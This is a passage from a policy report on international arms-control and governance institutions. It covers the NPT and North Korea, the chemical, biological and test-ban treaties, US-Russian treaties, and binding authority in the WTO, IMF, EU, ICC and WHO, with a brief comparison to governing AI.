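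The country with a monopoly on the bomb officially proposed to give it up, so radical plans can become government policy. Officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported the proposal for a time, so such people can be allies, if unreliable ones. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that radical plans are likely to get a hearing when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, but a single case cannot show whether either alone would have been enough.

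Their lesson that a workable scheme is hard to agree on has the best support, because it draws on other cases besides 1946. Disputes over inspection also helped prevent limits on aircraft between the world wars and a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The related lesson that attempts at cooperation carry real risks also rests on the problem of inspection, since a state that opens itself to inspection may help an enemy.

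The lesson about secrecy rests on good documents, but they come from only one country. They show that secrecy protected Groves's mistaken forecast and left military planners guessing how many bombs they had. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that secrecy often works against cooperation, but they note exceptions, such as President Nixon's approach to China. The evidence that American policy was muddled is equally strong. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". But most policymaking may be similarly muddled, and the evidence does not show that the muddle caused the plan to fail.

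The lessons about public opinion and technical experts are less certain. Fear of Soviet spies turned Americans against sharing atomic information in early 1946, but this happened in one democracy just after a world war. Zaidi and Dafoe want experts to have a central role in drafting proposals. Oppenheimer and his colleagues produced the most detailed plan anyone had, but they were also the source of the misplaced faith in denaturing. Officials often dismissed scientists as naive, especially those who, like Albert Einstein, campaigned for a world government.

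The weakest advice is to look for officials who are about to leave office, on the theory that they are freer to be idealistic. It is based on two members of the same administration. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for international control just before he retired in September 1945, and Byrnes set up Acheson's committee when his position was weakening, but either might have done the same with years left to serve.

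Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways AI differs from atomic energy in 1946. Private companies develop most of it, many more people have access to it, and outsiders would find it harder to monitor. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, whereas the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit. These differences would all tend to make control harder. But Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests, which would tend to make control easier.

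## What happened in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

After the 1946 plan failed, governments settled for narrower treaties, each covering one kind of weapon or activity. These treaties differ on who may inspect, who decides that a state has broken the rules, and what happens next. They also differ in how they treat the great powers. The main nuclear treaty gives five states privileges as recognized nuclear-weapon states, while the chemical treaty gives them none.

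### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and nearly every state has joined it. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That promise has no deadline, and nobody inspects whether the five keep it.

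IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, compare it with the owner's accounts, and install seals and cameras. In the five nuclear-weapon states, they do this only at civilian plants that the government has offered, and the government can withdraw a plant. The offers began as a way to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, whose nuclear industries feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. They were never meant to control nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the NPT.

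The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. No member has a veto. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/419*, a record of one such finding, explains that the agency's statute requires the Board to report any breach to the Security Council. The Board can cut off technical aid, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A permanent member can therefore veto those sanctions to protect a friendly government, even though it cannot block the Board's finding.

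### How North Korea left and built a bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared its nuclear material in May, and inspections began. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste, but North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military.

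In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection" of the two sites, and the Board supported him. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to comply but contained no penalty. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations.

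The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice, then suspended it one day before the three months were up, during talks with the United States. It then allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The IAEA's Board stopped all non-medical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and the country left the agency three days later.

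An agreement with the United States ended that crisis in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and related plants, and eventually to dismantle them, in exchange for modern power reactors and fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at the main site, Yongbyon, to monitor the freeze.

The arrangement lasted until late 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. The oil deliveries stopped. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern". The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea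 tested a nuclear bomb.

The IAEA did well at the start, since it found the discrepancy within months and its Board voted on it without a veto. Enforcement failed. China was North Korea's main ally and could have vetoed sanctions in 1993 or 2003, which probably helps explain the Security Council's mild response. But the veto doesn't explain what came later, because all five permanent members voted for rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2017 and North Korea still kept its bombs. Force was a poor option even before 2006, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

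The right to leave the NPT also helped North Korea, although nobody has settled whether it left lawfully. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and cannot decide who belongs to it. According to the fact sheet, neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council had issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea was still a member. The 1994 deal probably delayed the bomb more than any ruling did. It stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years because the United States was paying for the freeze and inspectors could verify it.

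### Chemical weapons: the same rules for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans the weapons for everyone, with no exception for states that already had them. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. By then, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world.

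Foreign inspectors therefore worked for years at American and Russian military depots under the same rules that applied in Albania and India. This shows that a worldwide body can inspect the great powers on equal terms. It is weaker evidence that the treaty made them give up something they valued, because the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, and in 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. The treaty may therefore have been shallower, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, than one would guess from the tonnage destroyed. But it did turn deep cuts into complete destruction, and it brought in other countries.

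The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an unusually strong rule for suspicious sites. Under *Article IX*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice to the host. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the OPCW Executive Council's 41 elected members (at least 31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

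As with the snapback rule for Iran, deadlock here allows action to go ahead instead of blocking it. A permanent member of the Security Council has at most one of the 41 votes, and none if it is the accused.

The drafters also tried to ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. A host may shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and may offer other proof of its innocence instead of full access. It can refuse to admit an observer from the accusing country, but the inspectors' report must mention the refusal. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their landing, which is long enough to remove documents or drums, though chemical traces are harder to get rid of.

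Yet no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty for years without asking for one. Several features of the procedure may put accusers off:

- An accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message.
- If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent even if it moved the evidence in time.
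- The accused can demand an inspection of the accuser's own sites in return.
- The Executive Council reviews every request afterwards and can make an abusive accuser pay some of the cost.

Governments rarely explain why they did not do something, so it is hard to say which of these reasons matters most. The OPCW's staff cannot act in their place, because its director-general has no authority to start an inspection of a suspicious site alone, as FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent for a challenge inspection may have led Syria to think it could keep some weapons without much risk. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection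 in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Syria might well have refused, but a refusal would have been an obvious breach of the convention.

### How OPCW members got around Russia's veto

Syria had joined the treaty under pressure. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the treaty and give up its arsenal, and Syria handed over most of it within a year. But reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. The treaty bans the use of any chemical as a weapon, but Syria did not have to surrender its chlorine because it has many civilian uses.

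An OPCW mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW team to name those responsible. The team investigated ten cases, by Masterson's count. It blamed the Islamic State group for two and the Syrian government for four, including a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in October 2017, two days before the team published its finding on Khan Shaykhun. The mandate ran out the next month.

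Britain then took the matter to the OPCW, where all members have a vote and none has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify culprits in Syria (UN News, 2018). The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Syria, Russia, Iran and China led the opposition, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Win in the fight against chemical weapons* (2018). None of the opponents' five proposed amendments won more than 23 votes. That November a Russian-backed attempt to restrict the new investigators also failed, by 82 votes to 30 (The Moscow Times, 2018).

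Russia objected that the decision intruded on the Security Council's work, that it exceeded the OPCW's powers, and that 111 of the 193 members had not voted for it (Orakhelashvili, 2020). The last objection is weak, since abstentions and absences don't count under the treaty's voting rule. The objection about powers is more serious, because the treaty does not expressly give the OPCW the job of assigning blame in such cases. But naming a culprit does not coerce anyone, so the decision left the Security Council's enforcement powers intact.

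The new team's first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian government responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to disclose its remaining weapons. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, this was the first time in the treaty's 24 years that members had used its provision for penalties. President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not comply. According to FDD (2025), cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities promised to dismantle what was left.

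A majority of OPCW members could thus take over identifying who was guilty, but they had no comparable substitute for Security Council sanctions. They have had even less power over Russia itself. OPCW laboratories confirmed that the poison used against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and Masterson noted three years later that the OPCW had never formally investigated Russia. In 2023 the members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time, according to FDD (2024). UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) reports that Russia received 46 votes in November 2026 and failed to win a seat for the fourth time running. Russia loses prestige and a vote without the seat, but there is no sign that this has changed its policy, and allegations of chemical weapon use in Ukraine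 continue.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors and only a small support office. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto an investigation of itself.

The Biological Weapons Convention had little effect on the two strongest states during the Cold War. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

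During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would expose defensive research and drug companies' secrets without catching cheats. They had an interest in protecting their own laboratories, but the problem was real, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would have to see a lot of legitimate work to learn whether anything was wrong.

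Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda in 2022 and created a working group that decides by consensus, which gives every participating government a formal veto. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's August 2026 meeting. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. By the end of the meeting, delegates had agreed at least informally on about 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but none of it is final until every participating government accepts the whole text.

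The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The draft provides for a scientific advisory body, a scheme for technical help and another working group to discuss verification further, but not for inspections. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### The test ban that has never taken effect

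Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also faced a consensus rule. In August 1996 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva failed to agree unanimously on the text, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

This got around the formal veto in Geneva, but any of 44 named states with nuclear technology can still block the treaty, because it takes effect only after all of them have ratified it. The Arms Control Association lists nine whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the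 American position. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but this did not bring the treaty into force because the same nine ratifications are still missing.

Even so, a preparatory commission, the CTBTO, has built most of the planned monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Different stations detect shock waves in the ground or oceans, very low-frequency sound, or radioactive particles and gases in the air. The network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

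An American accusation in February 2026 showed the network's limits. The United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test in June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site. The stations had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. CTBTO (2026) said that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data alone could not show what caused them. China denies conducting a test.

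The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Until it is, the United States cannot use it to demand an inspection of Lop Nur, and China cannot use it to invite one to clear its name. Even if the treaty were in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, whereas an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

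None of the five recognised nuclear states has openly tested since 1996, an impressive record after more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) explains only part of this restraint. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty was written, and both had gathered enough data to maintain their weapons without testing. Each of the five also has reason to expect that if it tested, the others would too, so the restraint is largely self-enforcing. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis", and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that this would probably lead other states to test as well.

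### Treaties that Washington and Moscow checked themselves

The deepest cuts in great-power nuclear arsenals came from treaties that involved no global body. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah.

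The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The two sides had a joint commission for such disputes but no outside judge, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier, although the inspections covered specific sites and might have missed a new missile elsewhere.

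New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors would pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. This worked for nine years, until the two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits.

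New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), but their statement did not replace the expired limits.

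### Whom did these treaties restrain?

The nuclear system restrains other countries far more than it restrains the five permanent members of the Security Council. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, many fewer than officials feared in the early 1960s. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan from building one. But inspections made it easier for such countries to trust that their neighbours were not building one either.

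The great powers accepted real limits. They destroyed chemical stockpiles and thousands of nuclear missiles and let foreigners watch, mostly when they expected the other side to do the same. The nuclear limits lapsed once either government stopped seeing enough benefit in them. None of these treaties offers a clear case of a great power giving up something it valued because an international body had ruled against it. Russia kept its Syrian policy after losing the 2018 vote. But that vote shows that a body can keep investigating over a great power's objections if its founders gave nobody a veto and enough other members are willing to pay for the work.

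The table applies the five levels of authority to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Host talks | Set standards | Inspect | Make binding rules | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, all declared nuclear material | Limited: the Board can demand access | Can cut aid; sanctions need the Security Council |
| IAEA, in the five nuclear-weapon states | Yes | Yes | Only at civilian plants they offer | Very little | Very little |
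| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same terms for all | Some, by two-thirds vote | Can suspend members' rights; UN sanctions need the Security Council |
| Biological weapons | Yes | By consensus | No | No | Complaints go to the Security Council |
| Test ban, while not in force | Yes | Technical standards for monitoring | Remote monitoring only | No | No |
| INF and New START, now ended | Yes, between the two parties | By mutual agreement | Each side inspected the other | Only if both agreed | No; each could retaliate or leave |

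## Where have states accepted binding decisions, and why there?

States have accepted a good deal of binding authority on matters other than weapons. China, France and the United States have each dropped a policy after an international body ruled against it, which no weapons treaty has clearly achieved. These were trade cases, where a government that loses does not have to fear for its survival.

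### How much authority states have handed over

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 international organisations on delegation and pooling for each year from 1950 to 2010. It covers six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy.

An organisation's delegation score rises when independent staff, parliamentarians or judges help to set the agenda, take final decisions or settle disputes. The pooling score starts from the voting rule: 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 for unanimity, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. The researchers then multiply it by weights for loopholes. For example, a body that makes policy by a two-thirds vote scores 0.66 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.25, if its decisions are only conditionally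 binding (a weight of 0.75) and apply only to states that ratify them (0.5). A body that needs unanimity but whose decisions bind all members at once scores 0.33. The first body scores lower, despite its majority voting, because outvoted states can ignore its decisions.

Among 51 organisations that existed between 1975 and 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. States gave up the least authority over suspending members and rewriting treaties. They often let an organisation's staff draft proposals, but rarely gave them a vote on the final decision.

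States have given up their vetoes more often in global organisations than in small ones. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, compared 72 organisations and found that those with three to six members typically required unanimity for everything, while global ones had dropped it for at least two or three of the six kinds of decision studied. An organisation with nearly 200 members could do little if every decision had to be unanimous. A wide remit made states keep their vetoes, probably because a government can't foresee which of its voters a future decision will anger. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, argue that states therefore tend to build either organisations with a wide remit among peoples who have a lot in common, or organisations with a narrow remit that any country can join. The UN's civil aviation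 body, ICAO, is narrow and global, and none of its members has a veto on any of the six kinds of decision.

Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with one dominant member delegate less to their staff. That fits the idea that the strongest state would lose the most freedom by delegating.

An organisation can keep its formal powers while governments lose interest in it. Debre and Dijkstra (2023), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, found that few organisations had lost authority or members since 1945, but that national leaders' mentions of them in annual General Assembly speeches peaked in 1996.

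### Outvoting states on the ozone layer

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined it. Its parties can tighten the limits without unanimous consent or ratification by any parliament. Article 2(9), as reproduced by Japan's trade ministry, METI, requires them to seek consensus first but allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The new limit then binds every party, normally after six months, according to the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

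The original rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave large economies extra weight. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries. No single state can block a decision under either version.

In 1992 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the change bound all of them. But they agreed on it by consensus, as they have on other adjustments, so the voting rule has worked mostly as a threat against hold-outs. The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

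Governments and companies had strong reasons to agree to cuts in CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to Americans than the cuts would cost, even if no other country made any. American manufacturers already faced a domestic ban on most CFC sprays and the prospect of more national rules, so they preferred limits that also covered their European competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes it could sell.

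The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive for countries with less to gain from it. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, and later to restrict imports of products that contained them. A non-party that wanted to export refrigerators therefore lost more customers each time another state joined. China and India held out for better terms, and joined after richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the switch to substitutes.

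Downs and colleagues regard the original Montreal Protocol as shallow. The later phase-outs went much further, but by then substitutes had made them cheaper. There is also some evidence that the treaty affected a great power's conduct. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties should have stopped producing by 2010, were rising again. Air samples from South Korea and Japan suggested that eastern China was a source. The Chinese authorities closed illegal factories, and within about two years emissions had fallen back. Scientists could detect the problem without inspections in China, and the government had little reason to defend the factories.

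### When the World Trade Organization overruled great powers

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its judges unusually strong powers in 1995. A panel hears each dispute, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. Under Articles 16 and 17 of the WTO's dispute rules, members adopt the resulting report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to put tariffs on the loser's goods.

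In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, including Florida oranges. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month, more than a year before they were due to end. The timing suggests that the ruling and the retaliation it allowed were decisive, although Bush claimed that the tariffs had achieved their purpose, and American companies that used steel had been complaining about the cost. China likewise scrapped its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, in January 2015 after losing a case the previous August.

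These cases count against the incentive-based version of the claim that no global body can compel a great power. In both, a government gave up a policy it had defended in court when other countries had only threatened its exports.

The United States did not accept the ruling in the next big steel case. President Trump imposed new tariffs in 2018 on grounds of national security. WTO panels ruled against them in December 2022, and the Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to judge American security. It appealed, although the Appellate Body had no members left to hear the case.

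The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal since December 2019, because the United States refused to agree to any new judges. Members appoint judges by consensus, so one objection leaves a post empty. Under Article 16 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. India, Indonesia and the United States have all done this. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits on the same day that it blocked new appointments (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

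The drafters had allowed rulings, but not appointments, to go through when members deadlocked, so one state could make the rule on rulings useless by blocking appointments.

American officials object that the judges created obligations that members had never accepted. The US trade representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls limits on the judges "vital to U.S. sovereignty" because they keep out rules that Congress hasn't approved. This is the risk of delegation that Abbott and Snidal describe, and some trade lawyers who want the Appellate Body back agree that it overreached. Other governments mostly want to restore it first. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's posts. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States blocked it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding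 additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Some WTO members, including the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators as a substitute for the Appellate Body. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and would like the substitute to cover all WTO members eventually. For now it can't bind the United States, which hasn't joined. WTO panel rulings also still take effect if the loser doesn't appeal. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the EU won the right to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over Spanish olives.

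Broader reform looks unlikely. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) describes years of talks in which members have failed to agree even on what needs reforming. They broadly agree on keeping the consensus rule, which allowed one member to leave the court without judges.

### Weighted votes in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that can't pay their foreign bills. Each country's share of the votes depends largely on its financial stake, and a majority of votes is enough for most decisions, including loans. A few major ones, such as amending the founding treaty or changing members' stakes, need 85 per cent. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it can block these decisions alone.

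In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The change did not take effect until after the US Congress approved it in December 2015.

The IMF and the World Bank score higher on pooled authority than any other organisation in Hooghe and Marks's sample. But Hooghe and Marks point out that lending decisions affect the borrowing countries, while richer countries control most of the votes. When the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, ending the currency system that the IMF existed to protect, the IMF could not make it resume. Its members later changed the treaty to allow floating exchange rates. The IMF's high score is therefore weak evidence that great powers will accept being outvoted on something that matters to them.

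### Majority voting in the European Union

The EU is a better test, although it is a regional body. On most subjects, a law passes if 55 per cent of member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. Blocking a law takes at least four governments, so France, which can veto a Security Council resolution by itself, can't stop an EU farm law even with Germany's help.

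In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill over majority voting because he feared that other members would outvote France on farm subsidies. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's officials warned her that Britain could lose votes on social policy and the environment. She accepted more majority voting anyway, because vetoes by other countries were a greater danger to the single market she wanted.

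France has also obeyed a ruling it disliked. In 1999 it refused to readmit British beef after the EU had declared the meat safe. The EU's court ruled against France in December 2001, and France lifted its ban in October 2002, while the European Commission was asking the court to impose daily fines.

EU members have kept unanimity for taxation, most foreign policy, treaty changes, the admission of new members, and the use of Article 352, which allows the EU to deal with problems the treaties didn't foresee. Hooghe and her colleagues would expect states to be most cautious in roughly these areas. But governments sometimes find a legal route that avoids a veto. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets under sanctions that all members had to renew every six months, so Hungary could have released the money by voting no. In December 2025 the EU used emergency economic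 powers, which need only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen indefinitely, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

Few international bodies could copy the EU. Its members share a market that they can't easily replace, and the EU can withhold the large payments that some of them receive from the common budget.

### A court that three great powers oppose

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Governments adopted its founding treaty in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7. The United States and China voted against it. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it, and withdrew its signature in 2016. France and the United Kingdom are members.

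The International Criminal Court can prosecute people for crimes committed in a member country even if their own country never joined. The United States has objected to this from the start. In 2018, as Zürn and colleagues recall, National Security Adviser John Bolton warned the court not to pursue Americans over the war in Afghanistan. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in 2020. The Biden administration lifted them in 2021, and later that year a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the Afghan investigation, citing limited resources.

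In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of 2025 the United States had put sanctions on eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, which cut them off from American banks and online services and from many foreign banks that feared breaking American law. Russia has opened criminal cases against court officials over the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have given the court jurisdiction over the war in Syria.

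The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, received him in 2024 and did not arrest him. The Philippines did arrest its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague. Duterte had taken his country out of the court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes.

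Because of great-power opposition, the court has lost money, staff time and probably some cases, and has been unable to try any great power's leaders. But it still exists and has detained a former head of state. Some smaller countries are also leaving. Burundi left in 2017, Hungary gave notice in 2025, and the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that year that they would go.

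### The pandemic treaty and the American withdrawals

After Covid-19, governments negotiated a treaty for more than three years under the World Health Organization (WHO), which adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Critics had warned that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns. The negotiators added a clause stating that the WHO has no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national policy, as quoted in Cliffipedia's *WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

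The clause helped to calm the argument about sovereignty, but the treaty cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts when they receive a virus sample, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026). Without such contracts, poor countries might hand over samples and still be among the last to get the vaccine, as many were during Covid-19. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Governments had ruled out giving the WHO power over them, but they still could not agree on who would pay and who would benefit.

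The United States took no part. Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it left in January 2026. That month it also left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and Trump ordered officials to end American participation in 66 more bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system, including the main UN climate treaty and the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, at the end of December.

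He did not put the IMF, ICAO or the International Atomic Energy Agency on that list. They give the United States influence over loans, common rules for its airlines, and inspections of other countries' nuclear plants, all of which it would find hard to replace. The United States lost less by leaving the WHO, because Americans still benefit when other countries contain an outbreak. The WHO lost its largest donor, but the remaining members raised their fees by 20 per cent and approved a smaller budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27.

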